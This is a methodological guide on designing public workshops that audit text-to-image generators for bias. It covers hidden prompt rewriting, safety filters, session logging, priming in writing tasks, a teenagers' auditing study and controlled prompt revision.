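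For *Rendering misrepresentation*, a commentary published by the Brookings Institution, an American think tank, Baum and Villasenor (2024) tested DALL-E 3 in March and April 2024 and examined the rewritten prompts as well as the pictures. When they asked for "a group of rich people", the rewritten prompt began with "A diverse group of elegantly dressed people", and slightly fewer than half of 20 pictures showed some variety in skin tone. When they asked for "rich people", the rewritten prompt did not mention diversity, and the pictures generally lacked it. The words "a group of" appeared to trigger the diversity wording.

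A workshop that compared these two prompts in an app would have seen a real difference, and might have concluded that the image model associates groups with diversity. But the test was small, and Baum and Villasenor print one rewritten prompt for each request and don't count how many contained the word "diverse". The trigger is a plausible explanation, but they did not establish how reliably it worked.

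Their third prompt, "a successful person", shows more clearly why the rewritten text is useful. All 20 pictures seemed to show a young white man in business clothes. In the rewritten prompt they print, the chat model had added the tailored suit and the office with a skyline view. But none of the 20 rewritten prompts mentioned ethnicity, gender or age, so the system must have introduced those defaults when it turned the text into a picture.

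Rewriting can also change a prompt's language. In *Image Generators Are Trying to Hide Their Biases*, Kayser-Bril tested three generators for the advocacy group AlgorithmWatch in spring 2024. The test used German and English prompts about candidates for the European Parliament and produced 8,700 pictures. A German sentence about Hannah Neumann giving a speech became an English one about "a blonde female politician". Another prompt described the politician Martin Häusling having dinner with staff, and the rewrite added two women and two men at the table, specifying a different ethnicity for each. Programmers could see these changes, but people using the ordinary interface could not. Workshop participants using that interface would have seen a blonde politician and had no way to know which part of the system had chosen the hair colour.

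### Filters before and after drawing

Refusals leave gaps in the evidence, and the gaps may not be random. In the AlgorithmWatch test, only 40 pictures were missing, but nearly all of them were for German prompts, and Kayser-Bril could not find out why. Participants might conclude from such a pattern that the image model handles German poorly, even if the prompts never reached it.

Image generators should seldom refuse ordinary prompts by mistake. OpenAI reported in 2025 that its system refused under 1% of acceptable requests in a test based on real-world use. On prompts from testers who were trying to get round the safeguards, the filters alone blocked about 6% of acceptable requests, and the chat model's own refusals raised this to about 14%. Workshops on subjects such as war or sexual health will probably get more refusals than workshops on jobs. OpenAI's system also refused to imitate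 living artists. If participants ask for the style of a living painter from their own country, they could mistake the refusal for ignorance of that painter.

ChatGPT's thinking mode, introduced in 2026, can turn a disallowed request into an acceptable one and draw that instead of refusing. When OpenAI tested prompts designed to break its rules, 22% of pictures in the standard mode broke them before the final checks, compared with 7% in thinking mode. If a participant asks for police beating protesters and gets a peaceful march, the image model may have accurately drawn a prompt that the system had already changed.

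Filters that check finished pictures can create a default that the image model does not have. Suppose the image model draws ten pictures of a mother breastfeeding, and the filter blocks the six in which skin is visible. The other four show the mother under a shawl. Someone who knows only about those four would reasonably think that the model always covers the mother.

### The image model's own departures from the prompt

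The picture may not show what the rewritten prompt specifies. Spennemann (2025), in *Prompt fidelity of ChatGPT4o / Dall-E3 text-to-image visualisations*, measured this in 430 pictures, 200 of women in creative and cultural professions and 230 of museum curators. Each began with a request to ChatGPT for a typical member of a profession at work. ChatGPT wrote a detailed prompt, and DALL-E 3 drew from it. Spennemann saved the prompt and the picture, then deleted the chat before making the next picture so that nothing carried over.

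The detailed prompts often left attributes open, and Spennemann set those cases aside. In the remaining 710 cases, where a prompt did specify the attribute, 15.6% of the pictures got it wrong. Combining the two sets gives these results:

| Attribute | Times specified | Wrong in the picture |
|---|---|---|
| Age | 74 | 38% |
| Clothing | 208 | 24% |
| Hair (women's set only) | 34 | 21% |
| Name tag | 64 | 11% |
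| Clipboard or tablet | 158 | 8% |
| Glasses | 172 | 4% |

The errors in age made people look too young. Of 58 curators whom the prompts described as middle-aged, 19 appeared to be under 30. A default can apparently override an explicit instruction, so a young face doesn't prove that the prompt didn't specify an age. The age figures are less certain than those for glasses or clipboards, because ChatGPT itself estimated the ages from the pictures. The 15.6% also measures how well DALL-E 3 followed ChatGPT's wording, which may have differed from what a user wanted. It can't be applied to newer image models, but organisers can use the same method with any generator that shows its rewritten prompts, by checking each picture against the text phrase by phrase.

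### What appears on the screen

A screenshot that a participant takes as soon as an image appears may differ from the final file. A user in *Introducing GPT Images 2.5 in the API and ChatGPT*, another forum thread, reported that ChatGPT first showed a picture labelled "preview" and then replaced it with a slightly retouched one.

According to The Decoder's *ChatGPT Images 2.0 is a breakthrough that could fundamentally reshape graphic generation*, ChatGPT Images 2.0 can make up to eight consistent images from a single prompt. If the system makes those images to match one another, their similarity is weak evidence of how much the results of eight separate requests would vary.

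### What OpenAI and Google disclose

OpenAI released its current image product on 4 November 2026. OpenAI's *Introducing Images 2.6* (2026) puts total use of the company's image products at 4 billion pictures a week. Programmers can send a prompt through a chat model, which automatically revises it and returns the revised text with the picture. They can also send the prompt straight to the image model, but current models return no revised prompt this way, according to *Images*, OpenAI's reference page for programmers.

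The missing text may mean that nothing revises the prompt. Microsoft's *Prompt transformation* gives that explanation for the OpenAI models that Microsoft hosts. But the newest image models also do some planning themselves. OpenAI's *Image generation* guide describes a "complexity" setting for Images 2.6 that controls how much the model plans before drawing. The default is high, and OpenAI warns that high complexity can introduce unwanted changes. Some of the elaboration that the chat model used to write down may now happen inside the image model, where nobody outside OpenAI can read it.

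Organisers can still compare the two routes by sending the same prompt to the same image model both ways, many times each. If the doctors are mostly men only when the request goes through the chat model, the rewriting is probably responsible. If both routes produce mostly men, the chat model is not needed to explain the result.

OpenAI no longer makes it easy to look up its image generators' defaults. In its 2025 tests on vague prompts such as "a doctor" or "a happy person", 79% of the individuals were male, compared with 86% for DALL-E 3. The system cards for Images 2.0 and Images 2.5 include detailed safety tests but no figures on gender or race.

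Google's Nano Banana Pro also reasons before it generates an image, according to The Decoder, so organisers who choose it should expect it to add detail to short prompts. The 2024 episode doesn't show how Google's products treat pictures of people today. Before the workshop, organisers can try a few prompts in the exact app they plan to use and check whether it displays the revised text. If it doesn't, they should record the rewritten prompt as "not visible" rather than "none", because the app may still have changed the prompt.

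### An app, a programming interface or a local model

The best generator depends on what the organisers want to claim after the workshop. An open-weight model is one whose trained network anyone can download and run on their own computer.

| | Consumer app | Programming interface | Open-weight model run locally |
|---|---|---|---|
| Realism | The product people actually use | Often the same image model, without the app around it | Few ordinary users work this way |
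| Control | Little | Version, size, quality, and sometimes whether to edit or start afresh | Every setting, including the random seed |
| Cost | Free with limits, or a subscription | From under 1 cent to about 21 cents for a square GPT Image 2 picture | No fee per picture, but a computer with a powerful graphics card |
| Repeatability | Poor, since the company can change the product at any time | Better, until the company withdraws the version | Best, since the files stay the same |
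| Ease of use | Easy for everyone | Easy once somebody has built a simple page for it | Hardest to install, and slow for a whole group on one machine |

An app suits a workshop meant to teach people about the products on their phones, and the organisers can describe their findings as results from that app. It is a poor choice if they want to draw conclusions about the image model, because it hides too much.

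For most other workshops, a simple web page connected to a programming interface is the best compromise. Participants see a text box and their pictures, while the software saves the original prompt, the rewritten prompt and any refusal. The artists in *Un-Straightening Generative AI* used a website like this. The page leaves out the app's memory and any hidden instructions, so the organisers should repeat the most interesting prompts in the app before claiming that ordinary users would get the same results.

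A local model is best for questions about the image model alone, because nothing rewrites or blocks a prompt unless the organisers install software that does. Its results apply only to that model, not to ChatGPT or Gemini. Anyone who keeps the files of an open-weight model can also continue to use it. By contrast, OpenAI retired DALL-E 2 and DALL-E 3 on 12 May 2026 and shut down the model from its 2025 tests on 23 October, so nobody can rerun the Tower Hamlets or Brookings prompts on the original systems.

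### Setting up the session

With an app, every independent prompt should start in a new chat, with memory and other personalisation switched off. In a product with memory, shared, ready-made logins like those in Tower Hamlets would let one participant's conversations influence the next participant's pictures. OpenAI notes that switching memory off does not delete past chats, and that ChatGPT may draw on them if someone switches it on again. New accounts made for the workshop, one per laptop, are safer than a facilitator's own account with years of conversations in it.

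Participants can try a revised prompt in a new chat, so that the earlier image doesn't affect the result, or continue in the same chat, which is closer to how people normally work. Either is acceptable, but the record has to show which they used.

A random seed is the number a program uses to generate the starting noise for a picture. On a local model, the same seed, prompt, software and settings should give the same or almost the same picture. That helps people reproduce a result, but a workshop needs a new seed for every picture. If the seed stays fixed by accident, everyone who types "a doctor" will get the same doctor and may wrongly report that the model lacks variety. OpenAI's listed options for its image tool do not include a seed, so organisers who use it can't recreate a lost picture and must save each one when it appears.

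Four pictures per prompt, each from a separate request, are enough for participants to notice a recurring feature, but reliable counts need many more. Generation time may limit how many pictures a workshop can make. OpenAI's *Image generation* guide says complex prompts can take up to two minutes, while the company's fastest current model can draw a low-quality picture in about six seconds. The organisers should use one quality level throughout, since a participant who gets a blurred face at low quality may mistake it for a failure to draw people like them. OpenAI's *GPT Image 2.5 prompting guide* also advises changing only one setting at a time when comparing results.

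Hiding the name of the generator makes sense when participants compare two or more. Somebody who has read about Gemini's pictures of soldiers may look for errors in a Gemini picture that they would overlook in one from another generator. The organisers can list all the companies on the consent form so that consent is informed, label the pictures A and B, and reveal which is which after everybody has given an opinion. Hiding the name is less useful with only one generator, and people in a public-learning workshop will want to know what they are using.

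### The session log

Each request needs its own line in the log, even when the prompt is unchanged, because a chat model may rewrite it differently each time. This invented example uses the programming interface that returns the rewritten prompt.

| Field | Example | What nobody can claim without it |
|---|---|---|
| Participant, date and place | P07, 3 December 2026, 14:12, London | That several people found the same problem, or that it appeared before or after an update |
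| Exact prompt | একজন ডাক্তার রোগীর সঙ্গে কথা বলছেন | That the participant left the doctor's gender open |
| Language and translation | Bengali, typed by P07. English meaning, added later: "a doctor is talking to a patient" | That the generator treats Bengali prompts differently, or that a translator did not add the gender |
| Rewritten prompt | "A male doctor in a white coat talks with an elderly woman in a modern clinic" | That the image model, and not the chat model, chose a man |
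| Product and version | OpenAI, through the chat model gpt-6.2-astra. Image model gpt-image-2.5-sunburst-2026-09-08 | That one generator differs from another, or has improved |
| Conversation | New, no earlier messages | That the picture resulted from this prompt alone |
| Settings | 1024 × 1024, medium quality, always a new picture, no seed available | That a change of wording, and not of settings, made two pictures differ |
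| Images | Request 1 of 4, saved as P07-03-1. Requests 2 and 4 also saved | That a result was common, since people tend to keep the striking pictures |
| Refusals | Request 3 blocked after drawing, category "sexual" | That the image model never draws something, since a filter may have removed it |

The model version in the log should be as exact as the product allows. OpenAI's list of models includes dated names like the one in the example, but also "chatgpt-image-latest", which could refer to a different model next month. For an app, the log can include the name shown on the screen, the chosen mode and the date.

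When OpenAI's programming interface refuses a prompt, it may show whether the block came before or after the image was generated and give a broad category such as "violence" or "harassment". An app may show only an apology, which a facilitator should copy word for word.

If an app hides the rewritten prompt, a participant can ask the chat model what prompt it sent to the image model, as the Prompt Engineering Guide suggests. The reply is newly generated text and may not match that prompt, so the log should label it as the chat model's reply.

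## Setting the writing task

The organisers' instructions strongly affect what participants write. A person who hears "describe any picture you'd like" will write different prompts from one who hears "find something offensive". This is one kind of priming, an effect of instructions or examples on what participants write or notice. Some priming is unavoidable because participants need a reason to write, but organisers can choose how much to use and when.

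### Five forms of task

| Form | Example instruction | Tends to find | Misses | Comparability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any topic | "Describe any picture you would like to see." | Subjects the organisers didn't know about | Often people, since many prompts contain none | Very low |
| Shared theme | "In one sentence, describe a visit to the doctor." | Different assumptions about one situation | Everything outside the theme | Moderate, since the topic is the same but the wording differs |
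| Own life | "Describe a moment from your last week." | Wrong clothes, food, rooms and customs | Defaults for attributes that the writer specifies | Low |
| Blanks | "Fill the gaps: a ____ waiting for a bus in ____." | Differences between jobs, groups or places | Participants' own phrasing | High |
| Paired prompts | "Change one word in your prompt and keep the rest." | Differences linked to that word | Anything nobody thought of contrasting | Highest within a pair |

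An open invitation can bring up subjects that no organiser would have chosen, as the Shahabuddin prompt did in Tower Hamlets. But many people don't use it to write about what they know best. In a pilot described in *WeAudit* (2025), Deng, Wang and colleagues asked 11 people, ten of whom had never used an image generator, to look for harmful pictures. Most did not draw on their own lives until the researchers told them to, although those who did found more to comment on. People may also stay with their first idea. In *Trash to Treasure* (2023), Smith, Schroeder and colleagues let 30 people write up to three prompts each for pictures that might help them build a sculpture. Half of them kept their first prompt and made small edits, so organisers who want three subjects from each person need to ask for three.

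A shared theme makes it easier to see what each person took for granted. Akdag's *Concept Visualization with Text to Image Generative AI* provides a classroom template with a shared theme, from Utrecht University in the Netherlands. Small teams of students receive a topic, and each student spends 10 to 15 minutes writing prompts about it. The students then show one another their prompts and images and discuss which words they chose, what they had imagined, what they expected the AI to know, and whether their backgrounds explain the differences between their images.

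In longer sessions, Akdag's teams also write prompts together. They choose at most two pictures from each member, list the words essential to those pictures, and build a new prompt from the words that overlap. This is a good teaching exercise, but a joint prompt is weaker evidence about defaults because it usually specifies more and nobody can tell afterwards who assumed what. The log should keep individual and joint prompts separate.

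Utrecht University tried the template on a course about multilingualism, where students made pictures of "the stereotypical Italian migrant". Choosing the words started a useful discussion of what people expect such a person to look like. The students then became absorbed in getting a better picture, and treated faults as shortcomings of the tool instead of asking where they came from. The organisers thought this happened because they had told the students to create images without explaining that discussion was the point. They also felt they had pursued too many aims at once. Each team filled in a single questionnaire, so the individual answers were lost.

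The Utrecht topic would also be unsuitable for finding defaults, because a generator that draws a stereotype when the prompt says "stereotypical" has only followed the prompt. "An Italian migrant" would have left the same attributes open without asking for a stereotype.

Having participants prompt for scenes from their own lives is the best way to find errors that outsiders would miss. In *Grillz on a hijabi* (2025), Solyst, Fong and colleagues describe a three-day fashion workshop for five Black Muslim girls aged 14 to 18 in the United States. The girls drew their own style on a worksheet and then tried to get AI tools to show it. The tools produced hijabs that left a fringe of hair showing and abayas that exposed the chest. When one girl used the word "Khaleeji", which can mean anyone from the Gulf, every image showed a man.

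The girls also noticed that most of the people in their pictures were white when they hadn't specified a skin colour. The workshop had begun with a discussion of biased AI, and this may be partly why they noticed, since it could have primed them to look for bias. That objection applies less to the errors in the clothing, which the girls recognised using knowledge they already had.

Personal scenes have two drawbacks. People remember their own lives in detail, so almost any picture of them will be wrong somewhere. *I Prompt, it Generates, we Negotiate* (2025) describes a participant who based a story on personal memories and struggled to correct pictures that did not match them. The other drawback is that personal scenes encourage detailed prompts, which leave less for the model to fill in. Participants in *Exploring Normativity in Stable Diffusion* (2026) found that prompts with fewer details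 gave more conventional pictures, such as an older woman with white hair, glasses and a cane. In a more specific storytelling task, they noticed that the model left out details they had written. Organisers can therefore ask for a single short sentence if they are looking for defaults, or let people write as much as they like if they are looking for misrepresentation.

Fill-in-the-blank prompts, like those in *Back to the Communities*, work badly when the fixed words give the generator too little information. *Evaluating AI-Generated Images of Cultural Artifacts with Community-Informed Rubrics* started with the prompt "a photo of a [artifact]" for objects from two Indian states, using their local names in Roman letters. The pictures were so plainly wrong that the team changed the prompts before asking community members for feedback. That made sense for a study of finer distinctions between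 pictures. In a workshop looking for failures, the wrong pictures would be worth keeping, although they wouldn't show whether the generator failed to recognise the name or could have produced the right object from a fuller description.

Paired prompts differ in one word or phrase. Deng and colleagues gave 45 university students a tool that could show the pictures from two prompts side by side, and 74% of the students' 164 reports compared prompts. The tool encouraged comparison, so this figure doesn't show that students would have compared prompts unaided. But comparison can reveal problems that are hard to see with a single prompt. One student saw nothing wrong with the pictures for "Pakistani people" until "Indian people" gave clearly better ones.

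The word that differs between two prompts needs to be chosen carefully. A teenager in another study compared "girls playing sports" with "guys playing sports". The girls in the pictures were young and played alone, while the guys were muscular, often shirtless, and played together. But "girls" often means children and "guys" usually doesn't, so the difference in age may come from the ordinary meaning of the words. "Women" and "men" would have been a better-matched pair.

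Organisers can combine a shared prompt with prompts that participants write themselves. In *Seeing Twice* (2025), Kunzler Maldaner, Deng and colleagues gave each of 15 participants the same first prompt, "a fancy dinner party", and then asked for two prompts based on their own experience. Each session took 45 minutes. The shared prompt produced eight pictures per image model in every session, and different people noticed different things in them. Some who had expected white men also noticed that every table was long and rectangular, in a more Western style than the round tables common in Asian cultures. The participants' own prompts covered subjects that the researchers had not chosen.

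### Recording expectations before anyone sees a picture

People find it hard to remember what they expected once they have seen the result, so Smith, Schroeder and colleagues recorded participants' expectations first. Participants chose a few pieces of discarded material, such as test tubes and pipe cleaners, and gave a facilitator a prompt for Stable Diffusion. While the generator worked, the facilitator asked, "Why did you choose that prompt?" and "What are you expecting to see?" The facilitator wrote down both answers before revealing the picture. Each participant could do this three times before building a sculpture.

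Only 36.2% of the pictures contained elements that the participants expected. That figure is weak evidence about social assumptions, because the image model was an early one and the prompts included "my hovercraft is full of eels". It is useful here because it shows what a team can measure when the facilitator records expectations first, as this one did. The team did not ask whether people already had a sculpture in mind until interviews afterwards, and it warns that the pictures may have influenced the answers.

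A picture can change people's preferences as well as their memories. In *Can we Debias Social Stereotypes in AI-Generated Images?* (2025), Barve, Mao and colleagues asked 17 people to describe or sketch what they imagined for prompts such as "a photo of a French person", and then showed them generated pictures. One participant said that conventional pictures of "a beautiful person", with light skin and Western features, matched their expectation, but preferred a more varied set after seeing it. An interviewer who spoke to this participant only at the end would have learned of the preference for variety, but not that the conventional pictures had matched the participant's expectation.

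People rarely complain about a default they share. If someone expects a male doctor and gets one, nothing seems to be missing. Having participants write down their expectations lets the organisers see when both the participant and the generator supplied a man, even though the prompt didn't specify the doctor's gender.

Free descriptions often leave out the details organisers need. Barve and colleagues found that participants seldom mentioned gender or ethnicity among their expectations, and spoke more about clothes, poses and backgrounds. Yet some revealed an assumption without stating it. One participant imagined a scientist with a white coat, huge glasses and a focused expression, and called the scientist "he" throughout. The record should therefore keep participants' exact words, and organisers should at some point ask directly about gender and ethnicity.

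Asking participants directly what they expect to see also primes them. If a sheet has boxes for gender and skin colour, people learn what the session is about and may change their next prompt. Organisers can reduce this problem by collecting the expectations in two steps. Participants first write all their prompts, with a free description or rough sketch of the picture they expect for each. Then, before seeing any pictures, they fill in a checklist on the age, gender, skin colour and clothes of each person they imagined, and on the place. The prompts are already written by then, so the checklist can't affect them. Every question needs the option "I didn't think about it", because otherwise people will invent an expectation to fill the box.

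Sketches are especially helpful for people who are still learning to write, or who think in a language the facilitator doesn't speak. They also show things people seldom put into words, such as who stands in the middle of the picture. A stick figure may show no gender or skin colour, so a sketch doesn't replace the checklist.

Without a record of expectations, it is harder to say who contributed what. *Negotiating Future Visions with AI-Generated Images in Cooperative Design Workshops* (2026) describes a group that suggested compact holographic displays for a city and received a picture with semi-transparent digital signs. A facilitator there helped participants distinguish the AI's additions from their own proposals, but facilitators can't remember every proposal in a room of 20 people. Practitioners in *From Fake Perfects to Conversational Imperfects* (2024), a study of AI images in the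 design of public spaces, also worried that the first pictures could set the direction for everything that follows.

Beginners may also discard a finding because they think they caused it. In *How Creatives Approach GenAI Image Generation* (2026), when pictures fell short of expectations, participants blamed their prompts, and indirectly themselves, rather than the model's limits or natural variability. A facilitator can say at the start that a surprising picture is worth reporting and doesn't mean the participant wrote a bad prompt.

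### The teenagers' auditing study

The most useful evidence on teaching people about bias comes from *Investigating Youth AI Auditing* (2025), in which Solyst, Peng and colleagues worked with 17 teenagers aged 13 to 17 in a US East Coast city. The team recruited them through community centres and after-school science and technology programmes. Most were girls, and most had some computing experience. The teenagers came in two groups, each for one two-hour session, and received $10 an hour.

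The session began with a discussion of what AI is and whether it can be wrong or harmful. Then the teenagers tried to "break" three products: the DeepAI image generator, Google's image search, and Google's search suggestions. The team explained that breaking a product meant getting a result the teenagers considered incorrect, disagreed with, or thought could harm people. On a worksheet, the teenagers wrote down each prompt or search, what they observed, and whether they thought they had succeeded. Afterwards they discussed their methods as a group.

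The teenagers then had a 15-minute lesson on bias. They looked for bias in three examples: generated pictures of "a wedding", image search results for "secretary" that showed mostly white women, and search suggestions for "why are asian". They discussed how biased AI can harm people and whether all bias is bad. Afterward, they tried to break the same three products again, with the same instruction but about half the time.

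The published results are percentages. The counts below are the whole numbers that match them, and they combine all three products.

| | Before the lesson | After the lesson |
|---|---|---|
| **All prompts and searches** | **114** | **64** |
| About identity, such as race, gender or a job | 13 (11%) | 31 (48%) |
| Controversial topics | 33 (29%) | 9 (14%) |
| Invented scenes | 23 (20%) | 9 (14%) |
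| Checks of known facts | 19 (17%) | 3 (5%) |
| Open exploration | 14 (12%) | 7 (11%) |
| Teenage trends | 12 (11%) | 5 (8%) |
| **All problems identified** | **110** | **66** |
| Harmful bias | 38 (35%) | 46 (70%) |
| Misinformation | 44 (40%) | 15 (23%) |
| Technical limitations | 24 (22%) | 4 (6%) |
| Inappropriate content | 4 (4%) | 1 (2%) |

The share of prompts about identity rose from 0% to 36% in one group and from 23% to 68% in the other. In the second group, one participant had mentioned biased AI pictures of CEOs during the opening discussion. The researchers had shown that participant the example more than six months earlier, in a different programme, so the effects of priming may last much longer than a workshop.

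In the final exercise, the teenagers used a tool that showed pictures from two prompts side by side. The team introduced it with examples such as "boy with a bow" and "girl with a bow", or "American man with his car" and "African man with his car". In each report, the teenagers rated the harm from 1 to 5, chose emojis for their feelings, explained why the result was harmful and to whom, and suggested an improvement. All 20 reports concerned identity. The researchers agreed that there was harm in 19 of them and found the reasoning convincing in 18.

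In the two open attempts, two participants wrote no prompts likely to bring out social bias, but both wrote some once they had the tool. One compared "African American person in the neighborhood" with "White American person in the neighborhood", and worried that children would grow up thinking some groups have better houses. The comparison and the structured form clearly helped people explain what they saw, but also made the session less enjoyable. The teenagers had been playful and sociable in the open attempts, with a lot of laughter, but they used the tool more individually and often reported disgust.

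### Better detection or priming?

In the table, the teenagers found about as many problems per prompt after the short lesson (1.03) as before it (0.96), but bias's share of those problems rose from 35% to 70%. That larger share doesn't necessarily mean that the lesson doubled their ability to detect bias.

The second attempt was half as long, which explains some of the decreases. If the teenagers' interests had stayed the same, they would have written about ten fact checks and six or seven prompts about identity. Instead, they wrote three fact checks and 31 prompts about identity. Less time can't explain why the number of prompts about identity more than doubled, so something else also changed what they wrote.

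The lesson is the most likely cause, but practice could have contributed. By the second attempt, the teenagers knew the three products, had used up their first ideas, and had heard one another's methods in the group discussion. The study had no group that made a second attempt without the lesson, so we can't tell how much of the change would have happened anyway. Solyst, Peng and colleagues acknowledge that their study was not a randomised trial.

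Some of the wording strongly suggests priming. After seeing search suggestions for "why are asian", one participant typed "why are African countries". After seeing the American and African men with their cars, the same participant compared "African boat" with "American boat". Deng and colleagues saw similar copying among their 45 students, one of whom reported on "professional" and "unprofessional" head-shots immediately after reading an example about hairstyles. These reports can still describe real faults, but organisers learn much less from ten people who find a fault the facilitator has just shown them than from ten who find it independently.

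Better detection would mean noticing a real problem in a picture that the same person would have missed before the lesson. The study gives a hint of this, if each prompt was counted at most once as showing harmful bias. Before the lesson, at most 38 of the 101 prompts that were not about identity showed bias (38%), even if every reported case came from them. After the lesson, at least 15 of the 33 such prompts did (45%), even if all 31 identity prompts also showed bias. So the teenagers apparently reported bias more often even when they hadn't written about identity. However, the difference is small, the counting assumption may be wrong, and some of those other prompts may also have been attempts to provoke bias by another route.

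A fairer test would show everyone the same pictures before and after the lesson, while a second group spent those 15 minutes on something unrelated. Judges who didn't know which group each answer came from would then decide whether the reported problems were real. In the teenagers' study, the researchers who taught the lesson were also the judges, and their agreement with the reports doesn't show whether the second attempt was better than the first.

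Priming participants to look at one subject also leaves them less time for others. Before the lesson, a participant who crocheted had noticed that the stitches in a generated picture were not real stitches, and one who knew a lot about sharks had checked the shape of their bodies and tails. Two teenagers at separate tables had both typed "brain rot", a phrase that one of them said only people their age use. Solyst, Peng and colleagues warn that support aimed at identity could narrow what young people look for, even though their main strength is finding things that others would miss.

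The instruction to "break" the AI had already primed participants to set traps, such as a prompt about an evil robot AI taking over Antarctica. The sessions also took place in the week before a US presidential election, which led to many political prompts. When a picture for "future president" showed one particular candidate, the teenager who had typed the prompt gasped, and others began trying election prompts too. Organizers who want to know what ordinary requests produce should ask for them, and have participants write in silence before they see one another's screens.

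Examples are still useful. Students in the *WeAudit* study took more than 12 minutes on average to submit a first report, and some said they wouldn't have known where to start without examples. Those who looked at more examples also submitted more reports for each prompt they tried, a strong correlation of 0.77, though keen students may have done more of both. The range of subjects remained narrow, with race and gender making up 69% of the tags for affected groups. The tool also showed students which topics others had covered, and 12 of the 45 said this encouraged them to try neglected ones. A workshop can do the same after the lesson by listing the covered topics on a wall and asking for ones that aren't listed.

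### A two-hour timetable

This plan suits about 20 people working in groups of four or five, using a web page that saves every prompt and runs several requests at once.

| Time | Activity | Instruction or material |
|---|---|---|
| 0:00–0:10 | Welcome and demonstration | One neutral prompt, such as "a red bicycle against a wall". "We want to see what the generator adds to your words." |
| 0:10–0:25 | Silent writing on paper | Three prompts of one sentence each: any topic, then a moment from last week, then a visit to the doctor. A description or sketch of the expected picture for each |
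| 0:25–0:30 | Checklist | Age, gender, skin colour, clothes and place, with "I didn't think about it" as an option |
| 0:30–0:50 | Generating the pictures | Exact wording from the paper, four separate requests per prompt. Each person notes what matched, what didn't, and what is missing |
| 0:50–1:00 | Break | Participants can leave or talk to the host's staff |
| 1:00–1:15 | Group discussion | Akdag's questions about words, expectations and differences within the team |
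| 1:15–1:30 | Lesson on bias | Defaults, stereotypes and harm, with two or three examples |
| 1:30–1:50 | Paired prompts | Each person changes one word or phrase in an earlier prompt, writes down the expected difference, and generates four pictures for each version |
| 1:50–2:00 | Close | What happens to the prompts, and a second question about sharing them |

Participants write before they see any examples of bias. Once they have been shown a white wedding or a male CEO as an example, the organisers can no longer find out what they would have typed or noticed without it. For the same reason, the three writing instructions go from least to most specific, and the facilitator should hand them out one at a time. If participants were asked to write about a doctor first, they might write another hospital scene when given a free choice.

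The warning about upsetting pictures still has to come at the start. It will prime the participants a little, but it doesn't need to mention specific groups or faults.

Participants already have their own pictures when the lesson begins, so the facilitator can follow each prepared example with one of theirs. The lesson also gives them names for things they may have noticed but been unable to explain. All the pilot users in the *WeAudit* study had trouble saying which part of a picture was harmful and why.

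Paired prompts come last because participants need a suspicion to test. Someone who got a male doctor in all four pictures can now try "a woman doctor", or keep the doctor and change the country, and see what else changes. This exercise also reveals the workshop's purpose more clearly than any other, so prompts written after it would no longer count as spontaneous.

The organisers should mark every prompt in the log as written before or after the lesson, and report the two sets separately. With two rooms, they can also learn how much the lesson contributes. After the discussion, one room has the lesson while the other writes more prompts. Then the first room writes for the same length of time, and the second has its lesson. This adds about 15 minutes, which the organisers can free up by moving the paired prompts to another day.

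If a session runs late, it is better to shorten the lesson or the paired prompts than the silent writing, because participants can return to the first two at a later meeting.

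## Having participants revise their prompts and discuss the images

When "a doctor talking to a patient" produces four men, a participant can revise the prompt to "a woman doctor talking to a patient". If all four new images show women who are convincing as doctors, the image generator can draw women doctors but tends not to unless someone asks. If it still draws men, or puts the women in nurses' uniforms, it has trouble showing women as doctors even when asked. Revision also shows how many attempts a participant needs to get the intended image, and what else in the picture changes along with the doctor's gender.

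A default is worth reporting even if one extra word changes it. Everyone who types the shorter prompt still gets the default, and the people it leaves out have to do the extra work. One of the artists in *Un-Straightening Generative AI* made 24 requests for "intimacy" without getting any same-sex couples, and said, "We have to work to adjust the prompts to be seen." The number of edits is a rough measure of that work, since someone who is happy with the default doesn't need to make any.

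### Changing one feature at a time

People usually revise a prompt until they like the picture. In *What is prompt literacy?* (2023), 30 college students started from a sketch and edited their prompts for Bing Image Creator until the picture closely matched what they had imagined. This is good practice in describing things but a poor way to learn what each word does, because a single edit may change several features.

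An artist in de Groote and Riccio's (2026) study, *Artists’ Strategies to Circumvent Representational Biases and Censorship in Text-to-Image Generation*, wanted an image of an ordinary gay man but kept getting shirtless, muscular ones. Putting the man on a street or adding the words "fully clothed" did not help. The prompt that finally worked placed him in the mountains, but it also described him as feminine, Japanese and over 35, and set the scene in winter. De Groote and Riccio credit the mountains, but the winter seems just as likely a cause, and nobody can tell which it was from that sequence of prompts.

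A workshop can avoid this with a fixed routine:

1. Save the first prompt and all its pictures.
2. Ask the participant to choose one feature to change, and to write down why and what should stay the same.
3. Change only the words for that feature, as a plain request.
4. Generate the same number of pictures as before, each from a separate request in a new chat.
5. Check the requested feature first, then look for changes in age, clothes, expression, surroundings and lighting.
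6. Go back to the first prompt for the next change. If the participant would rather build on a later version, note which one.

This invented record shows the result for one participant.

| Version | Prompt | Reason for the edit | Did the request work? | What else changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | a doctor talking to a patient | First idea | No edit yet. Four men in a modern clinic | |
| 2, from 1 | a woman doctor talking to a patient | "My own doctor is a woman" | Yes, in all four | The doctors look about 25 |
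| 3, from 1 | a doctor talking to a patient in Lagos | "I wanted to see my city" | Probably, in all four | Three of the clinics are run-down |
| 4, from 2 | a woman doctor in her fifties talking to a patient | "The last ones looked like students" | In two of four | Nothing obvious |

Versions 2 and 3 both start from version 1, so the participant can tentatively connect the younger faces with "woman" and the run-down rooms with "Lagos". If the participant had gone straight to "a woman doctor in Lagos", either word could have caused either change. Four pictures per version are too few to confirm these connections, but they give the organisers two specific ideas to test later.

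Participants should write down the reason for each edit before seeing the new pictures, because people can make the same edit for different reasons. One person might add "in a hospital" because the room looked wrong, and another because the doctor didn't look professional enough. De Groote and Riccio had the artists think aloud as they worked, since people who explain themselves later may forget a first reaction or rationalise it. That worked in one-to-one sessions, but in a room of 20 it would influence everyone within earshot, so a written line is better.

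The website these artists used made a new picture after every change of wording, so a different background might be due to the edit or to chance. A chat app that edits the existing picture may instead hide a side effect of the new wording by keeping the old room and lighting. Generating several pictures from scratch for each version of the prompt, as in step 4, reduces both problems.

### How well revision works

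The study closest to this method is *Toward Community-Led Evaluations of Text-to-Image AI Representations*, whose 21 participants with disabilities, health conditions or access needs chose their own topics and wording. Bennett, Kane and Harrington conclude that editing prompts was largely ineffective at improving how the images represented these groups. That conclusion doesn't specify a success rate, and some edits may have helped. The finding is important because others had proposed better prompting as a remedy for misrepresentation, and these participants knew the subject from their own lives.

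Disabled people had already raised the problem of how much users had to rely on careful prompting to get satisfactorily diverse pictures. *They only care to show us the wheelchair* (Mack, 2024) reports on eight focus groups in which 25 people with disabilities discussed it.

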